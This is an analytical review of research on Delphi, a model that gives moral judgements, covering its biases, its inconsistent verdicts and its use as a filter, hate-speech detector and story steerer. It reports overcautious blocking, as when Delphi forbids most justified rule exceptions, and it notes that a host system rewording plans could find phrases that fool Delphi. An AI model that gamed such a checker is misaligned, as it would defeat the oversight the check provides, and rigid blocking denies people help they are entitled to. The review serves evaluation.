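"Poor people have the right to own property" can be a factual claim about the law or a moral claim about what everyone is owed. Someone who denies that North Koreans have the right to leave their country may be criticising the government, and would probably agree that they should have that right. The statement about slavery is even more ambiguous because "are held in slavery" has no moral wording, so someone who agrees with it could be reporting an abuse.

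Rewording the statements with "should have" removes the factual reading and eliminates 90 of the 105 errors. Most of the original errors therefore seem to come from ambiguous wording rather than a judgement that some people deserve fewer rights. The word "should" might also make Delphi more likely to agree with almost any statement, which researchers could check with a set of objectionable "should" statements. The remaining 15 errors, which are harder to excuse, include statements about homeless people and people from North Korea. Jiang and colleagues attribute these errors to strong biases in the data.

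Delphi outputs the same class label when it disagrees with a factual claim as when it disagrees with a moral one, so a host system has to remove this ambiguity from a statement before submitting it. This is easy if the host writes its own statements. It is harder for a program that screens news summaries, for example, because Delphi could disagree with an accurate report of an abuse and the program could then delete the report.

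### Extra training on public queries

To reduce these errors, the researchers collected 78,131 queries from the public demonstration. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality, with some overlap. The rest were general queries that people asked often. At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. This gave about 200,000 labelled examples, which the researchers added to the Norm Bank to train Delphi+. They kept conflicting labels where annotators disagreed.

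Delphi+ made 55 errors with "have" (0.68%) and 11 with "should have" (0.14%). Its class-label scores on the Norm Bank stayed within 0.2 percentage points of Delphi's, so the improvement came with almost no loss of performance in ordinary use.

The improvement was uneven. Errors about socio-economic status fell from 30 to 10, but errors about disability stayed at four and errors about religion rose from one to two. With "should have", total errors fell only from 15 to 11. The published significance tests don't show whether that fall is more than chance, because they compare each figure only with Delphi's original 1.30%.

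It is also unclear which of the new examples helped. The researchers searched specifically for queries about gender and race, yet Delphi had made only five errors on those subjects, all about race. Most of the improvement was on queries about country of origin and socio-economic status. Perhaps Delphi+ learned more generally that mentioning a group is no reason to disapprove, but nobody trained versions on separate parts of the data to test this.

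This kind of repair depends on knowing what people will ask. The Delphi team's demonstration had received over four million queries by 2022. The developer of a host system for hospitals or schools would need a similar record of queries from that setting, and would have to pay annotators to correct the model's answers.

### Situations with changing context

The tests of judgement outputs focus more on details of the situation than on groups of people. On the 259 situations with added or changed details, Delphi gave about 29 wrong answers (88.7% correct) and GPT-3, in its best setting, gave about 64 (75.4% correct). GPT-3 tended to keep its first verdict as more details were added. Its mistakes included approving of "exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child" and disapproving of skipping work when sick.

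Many of the 259 situations are variations on the same action, so they are not independent. If Delphi happened to handle a few of the starting actions well, dozens of its answers would be better as a result. The team also wrote the situations itself, in short phrases much like those in the Norm Bank.

Jiang and colleagues report failures they found outside this test. Delphi labels practising the drums "okay" at 12:00pm and 12:15pm, but "rude" at 12:30pm. It judges that killing a bear is wrong, even if the bear is cute, but gives an incorrect answer if the bear is ugly. It labels torturing a cat "in secret" as "cruel", but torturing it "if others don't see it" as "okay". It labels performing genocide "wrong", but "okay" if it creates jobs.

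In the last example, a phrase that usually appears with good actions affects Delphi's judgement more than the action itself does. A person would weigh the jobs against the deaths. Delphi does any such weighing within a single prediction, with no separate step for it. Delphi-Hybrid, which adds written moral rules, was partly a response to errors like this.

How much such an error matters depends on how the host uses Delphi. A calendar program that moved drum practice from 12:30 to 12:15 would be making a minor mistake. A planning program that reworded each rejected plan until Delphi rated it acceptable would be dangerous, because it would search for the phrases that make Delphi fail. The phrase "if others don't see it" may be rare in ordinary queries, but a search could find it quickly and reuse it. The error rate on ordinary queries therefore probably underestimates the error rate for any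 host that optimises against Delphi's verdict.

One easy precaution is to also submit the action without its purpose, and in several wordings. If Delphi labels "performing genocide" wrong but the longer version okay, the host can stop and ask a person. But some added details should change the verdict, as when someone kills a bear to save a child, so the host would also stop in many cases that Delphi gets right.

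### Customs and idioms

Delphi's outputs reflect some customs outside the United States but miss others. It labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it labels the same greeting "okay" in Qatar, which Jiang and colleagues count as a mistake, and eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

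These errors are hard for a host system to detect because Delphi has no label for "I don't know". When it lacks knowledge of a country, it judges by American norms, in the same words it uses for a well-founded answer. A travel assistant that relied on Delphi would give bad advice about Colombo in the same tone as good advice about Paris.

Idioms cause a similar problem. Delphi correctly disapproves of riding on someone's coat-tails and accepts it "while you learn the ropes", but it labels telling someone to "break a leg" as "rude" and being "all eyes and ears" as "bad". A chatbot that filtered its replies through Delphi might therefore refuse to wish an actor luck by saying "break a leg".

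### Justified exceptions to rules

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models can predict when people accept breaking an ordinary rule for a good enough reason, and included Delphi for comparison. They used 148 short scenarios from studies in moral psychology: 66 about cutting in line, 54 about interfering with a neighbour's property and 28 about an invented summer-camp rule against cannonballing into the pool.

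The researchers varied the reason for breaking the rule, who would benefit and who would be harmed. At least 149 US residents judged the scenarios in each of the three studies. For example, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone skip the line because their flight leaves in three hours. People tended to accept breaking the rule in 58 of the 148 scenarios.

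A program that always answered "no" would therefore be right in the other 90 cases, or 60.8%. Accuracy overstates how well such a program judges, so Jin and colleagues also report a weighted F1 score, which depends on how well a model recognises both the acceptable and the unacceptable cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Share of errors that wrongly forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 60.8% | 46.0 | 100% |
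| Delphi | 61.3% | 48.5 | 97.7% |
| Delphi++ | 62.2% | 58.3 | 76.8% |
| InstructGPT | 64.4% | 53.9 | 98.5% |
| MoralCoT | 66.1% | 64.5 | 67.0% |

Delphi was right in about 91 scenarios, one more than the program that always answers "no". The figures imply that it recognised only about two of the 58 acceptable exceptions. For the line and property scenarios, its F1 scores are the same as that program's, so it apparently answered "no" to all 120. Those scenarios include the diabetic customer, and a man who paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter because a stranger will otherwise kill his son.

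This result is surprising because Delphi rates killing a bear to save a child as acceptable. The length of the scenarios is probably part of the explanation. They average 52 words, while most inputs in the Norm Bank are a phrase or a sentence, and Jiang and colleagues list long, convoluted situations as a weakness. Some of the scenarios also state the rule, which may push Delphi towards "no". Delphi seems to take account of context mostly in short inputs like those it was trained on.

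Delphi++ is trained on the Norm Bank plus 200,000 situations from the public demonstration, which matches the description of Delphi+. It recognised about 15 of the 58 exceptions but also allowed about 13 violations that people would not accept, so the extra training made it less rigid but not much more accurate.

The other models did not do especially well either. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, was almost as strict as Delphi. MoralCoT, which had the best score, prompts InstructGPT with a series of questions before requesting a verdict. The questions include what the rule is for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. Delphi gives its verdict in one step, so a host system cannot easily add questions like these.

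Jin and colleagues also compared each model's probability of "yes" with the share of people who said yes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Delphi was off by 0.42 on average, and a random baseline was off by 0.35. At least on these scenarios, a host would have estimated the share of people who approve more accurately by guessing at random than by using Delphi's probabilities.

A care robot that needed Delphi's approval to skip the line would leave the diabetic patient waiting. The developer could make the robot less cautious by requiring a higher score for "bad" before it stops, but Delphi also approves of acts it should reject, such as genocide that creates jobs. Changing the threshold would therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

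### Principles and cases

Delphi was trained on individual judgements, so any general principles it follows have to be inferred from its answers. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to infer them with three questionnaires that psychologists use on people. They also gave Delphi some well-known moral dilemmas. They had access only to the public demonstration, version 1.0.4, which the Delphi team had already updated to prevent racist and sexist answers.

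The first questionnaire has 44 items on what makes an action right or wrong. Each concerns autonomy (personal rights and freedoms), community (duties and hierarchy) or divinity (purity and religion). The researchers turned each item into ten statements, such as "An action that is socially acceptable can never be wrong". Each answer that supported the principle scored one point, and each neutral answer scored half a point. Delphi's scores were highest for autonomy, then divinity, then community.

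The second questionnaire measures five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Delphi scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. This ranking is less reliable than it looks because it depends partly on how Delphi handles words like "rarely" and "sometimes". Delphi agreed with all of the questionnaire's concrete statements and rejected almost all of their direct opposites, so the researchers had to add milder opposing statements, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", to separate the foundations.

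The third questionnaire measures two parts of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good. Delphi always supported treating everyone's welfare as equally important, and never supported harming one person for the greater good. It judged it wrong to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb from killing hundreds, but it labelled not torturing the person as discretionary rather than good, with the text "It's expected".

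Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's principles resemble those of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, and that most of the annotators were people of this kind. The resemblance is real, but attributing it to the annotators is partly a guess, because none of the source datasets recorded their politics. The researchers relied instead on earlier findings that workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site lean towards the Democrats.

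The dilemmas show that these principles are little help in predicting a particular verdict. Delphi had rejected harming one person to help others, so the researchers expected it to oppose pulling a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from five workers to one, but it answered "It's ok". It opposed pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, and it opposed the sacrifice in all eight other dilemmas they tried.

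They also gave Delphi five stories about harmless but disgusting acts, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. Delphi condemned all five, though earlier research had found that people who base their morality on autonomy are unlikely to condemn such acts.

Sixteen more stories described breaches of convention, such as a man putting ketchup on his chicken Caesar salad. A group of 330 people had rated this sort of behaviour only 0.2 for wrongness on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 wrong and none discretionary, its label for personal choices. This is partly a matter of definition, since the Norm Bank uses "bad" for rudeness as well as immorality, but what a man puts on his own salad is clearly a personal choice.

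A system that used Delphi to restrict an agent would therefore block a lot of harmless behaviour. Its developer also could not reliably predict Delphi's judgement outputs from its agreement outputs, so checking that Delphi accepts the right general principles would be a poor substitute for testing it on thousands of cases, even though it takes much less work.

Delphi's agreement outputs are also sometimes inconsistent with each other. It rejected both the claim that actions in keeping with a society's traditions are never wrong and the claim that such actions may be wrong, although one of these must be true. The claim that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition scored 3.5 out of 10, while the same claim about actions in accordance with the scriptures scored 10.

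Fraser and colleagues' third example is less convincing. Delphi agreed that people should be loyal to family members who have done wrong, and also that an action may be right if it opposes the family's beliefs. Many people believe both, and a person can be loyal to relatives while disagreeing with them.

People are inconsistent too, but Fraser and colleagues argue that inconsistency is less acceptable in a model because it works more like a policy than a person. That seems right for host systems, since a host that accepts or rejects content based on small differences in wording will treat two users differently even when they mean the same thing.

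The verdicts can also change between versions. An early version of the demonstration answered "aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal. Neither of Delphi's answers conveys that split. A host connected to the live demonstration would have received the opposite verdict after the update, without any change to its own code.

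All these errors are harder to catch because Delphi gives no reasons for its judgements. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) asked PhD students to compare Delphi with a system that combines several ethical theories. Nearly all of them found neither system more helpful, because reasons are essential in moral deliberation and neither system provides any. A host has the same difficulty. It receives "It's ok" for the trolley switch and "It's not ok" for the bridge, with nothing to indicate whether the difference is principled or accidental.

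### Whose judgements Delphi matches

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examined how closely Delphi's verdicts match the opinions of different groups. The researchers selected 300 actions from Social Chemistry, favouring ones people might disagree about, and put them on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves. 612 people gave 11,294 ratings.

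The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each action and correlated these averages with Delphi's scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers did the same for GPT-4 and for the original Social Chemistry labels.

| Group | Ratings | Delphi | GPT-4 | Social Chemistry labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live in an English-speaking country | 7,315 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
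| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Other native language | 2,157 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| College education | 4,489 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Asian or Asian American | 1,160 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Black or African American | 465 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Lived longest in a Baltic country | 140 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Delphi matches white, college-educated English speakers better than most other groups, as one would expect from its annotators. Its judgements also correlated less with those of non-binary people (0.51) than with those of men (0.62) or women (0.60). But its highest correlation was with people from Baltic countries, and it matched Muslim, Hindu and Jewish participants slightly better than Christian ones.

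Group size may explain some of these differences. An average of many ratings is steadier than an average of one or two, so it usually gives a higher correlation. People living in English-speaking countries gave about 24 ratings per action, while Black participants gave fewer than two. Delphi could match both groups equally well and still have a lower correlation with Black participants' ratings. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of ratings from each group.

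Santy and colleagues also acknowledge that the volunteers needed internet access and chose to take part, and that people in the same demographic group can hold very different views. Correlation does not measure overall strictness, so a model could rate every action one step too harshly and still have a correlation of 1.

Delphi clearly outperformed GPT-4 on the Norm Bank. Here GPT-4 had the higher correlation with most groups, even though Delphi had probably seen many of the 300 actions in training and the researchers report no training of GPT-4 on Social Chemistry labels. This adds to the evidence that some of Delphi's lead on the Norm Bank comes from familiarity with its annotators' habits, which is less useful to a host system with a broader public.

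For some actions, no single verdict would suit everyone. One of the 300 was "telling a woman what to do", which on average women rated bad and men and non-binary people rated okay. If a host applies one verdict to all its users, that verdict will match some users' views and contradict others', and *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that any model that issues moral judgements reinforces norms in this way. A developer could at least find out in advance whose views the host will match, by having a sample of its intended users rate a few hundred actions and comparing their answers with Delphi's.

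## Retraining Delphi to detect hate speech and unsafe dialogue

A developer can fine-tune Delphi's weights further on a different task, such as labelling posts "hate" or "not hate". The retrained model outputs the new labels, so the host system never uses Delphi's agreement or judgement outputs. Delphi's earlier training can help only by giving the weights a better starting point, so that the model needs fewer examples to learn the new task.

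Retraining Delphi, unlike reading its judgements directly, lets a developer correct wrong judgements with new examples. But the developer can no longer see which of Delphi's judgements remain in the retrained model, and a hundred examples probably won't overwrite many of them.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi, Unicorn and T5-11B on the same examples with the same settings to test whether the starting model matters. The team had built Delphi from the other two models, which serve as controls. All three are the same size, so any lead Delphi has over Unicorn should come from the Norm Bank.

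### Hate speech from a few hundred examples

DynaHate is a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, defined as abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Annotators produced it in four rounds of increasing difficulty. In round 1 they wrote posts to fool an existing hate-speech classifier, and in round 2 they altered those posts according to set criteria. In round 3 they found hateful content online and modified it. In round 4 each annotator received a target identity and looked for difficult examples about it, both hateful and harmless.

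The researchers trained one set of models on 100 posts from round 1, and another on 100 posts from each round, or 400 in total. The scores below are macro F1. F1 for a label combines precision (what share of the posts given that label should have it) with recall (what share of the posts that should have the label get it). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "hate" and "not hate".

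| Training posts | Starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, round 1 only | Delphi | 86.3 | 71.1 | 66.3 | 65.1 | 72.4 |
| 100, round 1 only | Unicorn | 86.9 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 | 68.7 |
| 100, round 1 only | T5-11B | 86.7 | 62.0 | 49.9 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| 400, all rounds | Delphi | 88.8 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| 400, all rounds | Unicorn | 87.7 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 78.7 |
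| 400, all rounds | T5-11B | 87.2 | 79.9 | 74.7 | 73.2 | 79.1 |

Delphi has the best overall score in both cases, with 82.3 against 79.1 for T5-11B with 400 posts, and 72.4 against 68.7 for Unicorn with 100. But when the training and test posts both come from round 1, Delphi is last, with 86.3 against Unicorn's 86.9. The difference is not statistically significant, so the Norm Bank seems to have had no effect there. A hundred posts were enough to teach any of the three models to recognise similar posts.

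Delphi outperforms Unicorn on posts unlike the ones it was retrained on. When retrained on examples from round 1 only, it leads Unicorn by 4.0 points on round 2, 6.7 on round 3 and 5.4 on round 4. When retrained on examples from every round, its lead on individual rounds is significant only for rounds 3 and 4.

Jiang and colleagues reasonably argue that unfamiliar posts matter most, because hate speech keeps changing and labelled examples of the latest forms are always scarce. But labelling more posts helped more than starting from Delphi did. T5-11B scored 64.5 with 100 posts and 79.1 with 400, while Delphi scored 72.4 with 100. A platform that can pay annotators to label 300 recent posts should do that first, and could then start from Delphi as well.

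The second dataset, Latent Hatred, consists of tweets from hate groups and their followers. Much of the hate is indirect, conveyed through irony, stereotypes or resentment of minorities' supposed privileges. The researchers merged implicit and explicit hate into one class and compared the models twice, once with models trained on 100 tweets from Latent Hatred and once with models trained instead on the 100 DynaHate posts from round 1.

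After training on the tweets, Delphi labelled 71.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 67.1% for T5-11B and 66.5% for Unicorn. After training on DynaHate, it scored 69.4%, compared with 68.5% for Unicorn and 68.0% for T5-11B. The test set has 1,015 tweets, so Delphi's lead over the better of the other two models is about 40 tweets in the first comparison and nine in the second. Only the first lead is marked as significant.

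All these scores are low, and neither Delphi nor T5-11B could moderate a platform unsupervised. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply a majority baseline of about 62%. Correcting for this baseline gives scores of about 24% for Delphi and 14% for T5-11B.

Both controls did slightly better after training on DynaHate posts than after training on tweets from the dataset they were tested on, when one would expect the opposite. The result may depend a good deal on which hundred examples the researchers drew. They give one score for each condition, and their significance tests do not seem to account for this. I would want to see the leads of one to four points repeated with several different samples before relying on them.

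In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues report the hate-speech results as four percentages, two for macro F1 and two for accuracy. These look larger than the leads above because they are relative to the best control's score.

| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Best control | Delphi | Lead in points | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate, all rounds | DynaHate, all rounds | Macro F1 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 3.2 | 4.05% |
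| Latent Hatred | Latent Hatred | Accuracy | 67.1 | 71.0 | 3.9 | 5.81% |
| DynaHate, round 1 | DynaHate, rounds 2–4 | Macro F1 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 5.3 | 8.51% |
| DynaHate, round 1 | Latent Hatred | Accuracy | 68.5 | 69.4 | 0.9 | 1.31% |

### The five ETHICS tasks

The full ETHICS benchmark has five tasks, each based on a different idea in moral philosophy:

- Justice: is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or a reasonable claim about what someone deserves?
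- Deontology (the ethics of duties and rules): is this a reasonable excuse for refusing a request, or a real duty of someone in this role?
- Virtue: does this character trait fit what the person did?
- Utilitarianism: which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it?
- Commonsense morality: did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi and the two controls on 100 examples of each task. The table gives scores on the regular test set and then on the hard one, which the benchmark's creators filtered to be harder for models. The last column gives scores for ALBERT-xxlarge, a much smaller model trained on between 13,000 and 29,000 examples per task. These scores come from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, the paper that introduced the benchmark.

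| Task | Random guessing | T5-11B | Unicorn | Delphi | ALBERT-xxlarge, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 / 6.3 | 33.9 / 21.1 | 47.6 / 36.3 | 55.6 / 43.3 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
| Deontology | 6.3 / 6.3 | 16.9 / 11.0 | 24.7 / 17.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue | 8.2 / 8.2 | 1.6 / 0.8 | 20.1 / 14.2 | 29.5 / 18.2 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 / 50.0 | 82.8 / 70.4 | 80.3 / 70.2 | 84.9 / 76.0 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
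| Commonsense | 50.0 / 50.0 | 69.9 / 55.4 | 72.8 / 57.9 | 81.0 / 69.0 | 85.1 / 59.0 |

Delphi outscores both controls on every task, by 2.5% to 100.9% in relative terms. The largest margin is for deontology on the regular set, where Delphi scores only 49.6%, but that is about twice Unicorn's 24.7%.

Both the low scores and the large relative gain owe a lot to the scoring rule. Justice and deontology examples come in groups of four near-identical items, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four correctly. If its errors were independent, the score would be

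group score = (accuracy on single items)⁴

By this formula, 49.6% corresponds to getting about 84% of single items correct, and 24.7% to about 70%. These are rough estimates because the errors are probably not independent, but "from 70% to 84%" describes the improvement better than "doubled".

The virtue task puts its items in groups of five, in which one trait fits and four do not. A model that always answered "does not fit" would be right on 80% of the items but get no group entirely right. T5-11B probably did something close to this, since its 1.6% is well below random guessing. Some of the improvement on this task may therefore come from learning when to answer "fits".

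The smallest gain, 2.5%, is for utilitarianism, a task about what feels pleasant, where social norms are of little help. Delphi beats the fully trained ALBERT-xxlarge on this task, but so does T5-11B, so model size probably matters more than the moral training. On virtue, Delphi scores 29.5%, less than half of ALBERT-xxlarge's score with full training.

Delphi had already trained on 13,322 examples made from the short scenarios in the commonsense morality task, so that task is not a clean test of transfer. Delphi had not trained on the other four tasks.

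### Canary, a safety detector for chatbots

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), three of whom had also worked on Delphi, applied the same approach to conversation in *ProsocialDialog*. They wanted to stop chatbots from going along with whatever a user says. For example, when a user mentioned seeing someone overdose and telling nobody, GPT-3 and two other models condoned it.

ProsocialDialog is a dataset of 58,137 conversations, each up to six turns long, in which one speaker says something objectionable and the other responds constructively. GPT-3 drafted the objectionable lines so that people didn't have to. Crowdworkers then chose or wrote a rule of thumb, such as "You should look out for others", and based a reply on it.

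Three workers also labelled each of the first speaker's lines as casual, needing caution or needing intervention (for medical emergencies and imminent danger). If any worker chose intervention, that became the final label. Otherwise the label depended on the number of votes for caution: none for "casual", one for "possibly needs caution", two for "probably needs caution" and three for "needs caution". One worker's opinion can therefore change the label, which limits how accurately any model can predict it.

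Kim and colleagues trained a safety detector, Canary, on these conversations. Canary generates a safety label from the dialogue so far, followed by relevant rules of thumb if the label is not "casual". For a prank emergency call, it should generate a rule such as "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun". A separate chatbot can use the rule in its reply, and developers can update the detector without retraining the chatbot.

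The researchers built all versions of Canary on T5-large, so the version they call "Canary (Delphi)" takes its starting weights from a small model trained on the Norm Bank, not from the 11-billion-parameter Delphi. They compared it with versions first trained on Social Chemistry or on the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC), a set of chatbot answers annotated with rules of thumb, and with T5-large without this earlier training.

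| Starting model | Safety label, test accuracy | Rules of thumb, word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 73.4% | 38.9 |
| T5-large + Social Chemistry | 73.1% | 39.2 |
| T5-large + MIC | 74.0% | 41.2 |
| T5-large + Norm Bank | 77.1% | 43.3 |

Training on the Norm Bank raised the accuracy of the safety labels by 3.7 points. The gain is similar to those for hate speech, even though Canary's training set has 42,304 conversations rather than a few hundred posts. Starting from a better model usually helps less as the new training set grows, so this is a respectable result.

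Kim and colleagues also put Canary's rules into the prompts of GPT-3 and InstructGPT for 600 test conversations. Human judges preferred the replies written with the rules about two to three times as often as those written without them, both overall and for encouraging good behaviour. The content of the rules mattered, since judges preferred GPT-3's replies with Canary's rules in 55.7% of cases and its replies with irrelevant or random rules in 28.4%. These tests show that Canary is useful, but not how much Delphi contributed, because the researchers did not compare replies guided by different versions of Canary.

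Canary sometimes generates irrelevant rules or treats casual remarks as needing caution. Its annotators also resemble Delphi's: 73% were white, nearly all had lived in the United States for over ten years, and 62% leaned liberal. This resemblance may account for some of the Norm Bank's benefit, which would then be smaller for users with different views.

### Moral knowledge and other explanations

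Jiang and colleagues attribute the better hate-speech scores to the moral norms Delphi had learned, and Kim and colleagues give a similar explanation for Canary. But the Norm Bank also contains offensive posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which closely resemble the material a hate-speech detector has to classify. Delphi trained on 22,426 examples made from these posts, which is only 1.6% of its training data but more than 200 times the 100 examples used in the smallest hate-speech experiments.

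The tasks are also similar, since Delphi had learned to label posting something offensive as "bad" and a hate-speech detector makes much the same distinction. The corpus draws on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and Delphi's largest leads on DynaHate are in rounds 3 and 4, where annotators worked from online material. This fits the overlap explanation, although the controls also had the most room for improvement in those rounds.

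Jiang and colleagues did not remove the offensive posts in any of their published ablations, so the ablations cannot separate the two explanations. Training Delphi without those posts, and Unicorn on those posts alone, would help. If that Unicorn model did as well as Delphi on DynaHate, general moral knowledge would not be needed to explain Delphi's performance.

The Canary results provide a rough ablation of Delphi's training data. Social Chemistry makes up most of the Norm Bank, yet training on it alone left the accuracy of the safety labels 0.3 points below that of plain T5-large. Delphi's benefit must therefore come from the other sources, from the way the Delphi team converted the data into questions and answers, or from a combination of these with Social Chemistry. The other sources could plausibly explain it, because they include the Social Bias Inference Corpus and ETHICS, which supplied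 21% and 17% of ProsocialDialog's opening situations. Kim and colleagues kept the original division into training and test data, so Delphi may not have been trained on the test situations themselves, though it was trained on thousands of similar ones.

The deontology task provides the best evidence that something more general carries over. Delphi scores far above Unicorn on this task, which includes judging whether "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" excuses someone from walking it now. The Norm Bank's many rules about what friends, parents and colleagues owe each other might well help with such questions, whereas offensive posts do not.

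Even on ETHICS, some of the improvement does not come from training on moral judgements. The common-sense training that turned T5-11B into Unicorn raised the score on the regular justice test by 13.7 points, and the Norm Bank added another 8.0. On virtue, the gains were 18.5 and 9.4 points. Practice at answering short questions about everyday life seems to help by itself, and the Norm Bank provides over a million more examples of it. A useful control would be a model trained on the same situations with a non-moral label, such as whether each takes place indoors.

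Alternatively, the base model may already have had the knowledge, and the Norm Bank may only have made it easier to use. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested this idea on four newer open models. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, uses no correct answers supplied by humans. It starts with random labels for a few examples, then adds and revises labels, favouring sets in which the model can predict each label from the others and penalising logical contradictions.

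For all four models, the resulting labels matched at least 81% of a sample of 2,024 agreement examples from the Norm Bank. Three of the models did slightly better after fine-tuning on these labels than on human ones. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers describe the models trained on human labels as chat versions and the others as base versions. Still, human judgements seem to have added little to what the models could already produce.

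On ETHICS, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from about 58% to 80% on justice and deontology. Alizadeh and colleagues scored single items rather than groups, so the closest figure for Delphi is the rough estimate of 84% on deontology. Llama, the smaller model, came close to that estimate without any human labels, while Delphi had used over a million, plus a hundred from the task itself.

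This does not prove that T5-11B had the same hidden ability, since Llama 3.1 is a much later model. Delphi also matches 98% of the Norm Bank's agreement labels, well above 81%, so its training clearly taught it something, even if part of that was how to spot a reversed rule. But a developer starting from a recent model should not assume that the model needs the Norm Bank to learn hate speech or dialogue safety from a few examples. A fair test would compare the model trained on the Norm Bank with the same model trained on its own labels.

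## Steering a text generator with Delphi's answers

A developer can also use Delphi's judgement outputs, without changing Delphi, to choose between texts that another language model has written. This needs no labelled examples of the new task, but Delphi's errors directly affect which text is chosen.

Jiang and colleagues tried this with short stories. Their generator was GPT-2 (large), a forerunner of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2019. They used a copy fine-tuned on the ROCStories collection. Each story in it has five sentences of at most 70 characters. The researchers gave GPT-2 the first sentence of a story and had it write the other four, one at a time:

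1. GPT-2 proposes five candidates for the next sentence.
2. The program adds each candidate to the story so far, and Delphi gives each of the five versions a probability of being good, discretionary or bad.
3. The program subtracts the probability of "bad" from the probability of "good" and keeps the candidate with the highest result. If several score above 0.999, it picks one of them at random, which makes the stories more varied.
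4. The chosen sentence joins the story, and the cycle repeats until there are four new sentences.

Each story therefore takes 20 scores from Delphi, which is about fourteen times the size of GPT-2. Jiang and colleagues scored every sentence so that later ones would build on morally acceptable premises, although it would have been simpler to have Delphi choose from several stories finished by GPT-2. But the scores don't take later sentences into account, so the program will usually reject a theft in the second sentence even if the thief would have apologised in the fifth.

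### One round with invented numbers

Suppose the story begins "Tom found a wallet on the bus". The candidates and probabilities in this table are invented.

| Candidate | Good | Discretionary | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He handed it to the driver. | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| He looked inside for a name. | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| He used the cash to buy his mother's medicine. | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
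| He got off at the next stop. | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| He kept the cash and threw the wallet away. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −0.96 |

The program keeps the sentence about the driver, and GPT-2 then proposes five ways to continue the two-sentence story.

The third and fourth rows show a less obvious effect of the formula. Getting off the bus is almost certainly harmless, yet it scores lower than spending a stranger's money, which has a 38% probability of being bad. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the score can also be written as

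good − bad = 1 − discretionary − 2 × bad

Probability assigned to "discretionary" therefore lowers a candidate's score half as much as probability assigned to "bad". Good deeds score higher than ordinary events under this formula, but most stories need plenty of ordinary events. A developer who only wanted to keep out bad behaviour could rank the candidates by the probability of "bad" alone. Getting off the bus (0.03) would then score almost as well as handing in the wallet (0.02).

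### How people rated the stories

The researchers compared Delphi with three other ways of continuing 100 first sentences from a part of ROCStories that they had not used to fine-tune GPT-2. The first, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next word. The second, beam search, keeps several probable versions of the text going at once and returns the most probable one. The third used the same re-ranking procedure but replaced Delphi with a sentiment classifier, a program that detects whether a text is positive or negative in tone.

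Three people rated each story. The score for language quality averages their ratings of grammar, fluency, flow and interest. To measure moral content, the researchers asked about care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, which are four of the five moral foundations (all but authority). They also asked about impact, meaning whether the characters end up better or worse off. They call these five measures "prosocial".

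| Measure | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Sentiment classifier | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32.7 | 28.0 | 39.3 | 51.3 |
| Fairness | 28.7 | 31.0 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Loyalty | 26.0 | 22.7 | 32.0 | 36.7 |
| Sanctity | 34.0 | 33.7 | 39.0 | 43.7 |
| Impact on characters | 26.8 | 38.8 | 51.0 | 64.2 |
| Language quality | 55.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

Steering with Delphi gives the highest score on all five prosocial measures. Jiang and colleagues report relative gains of 12.1% to 30.5% over the best other method on each measure. In points, the gains range from 4.7 for loyalty and sanctity to 13.2 for impact. Language quality is nearly the same as with beam search or the sentiment classifier.

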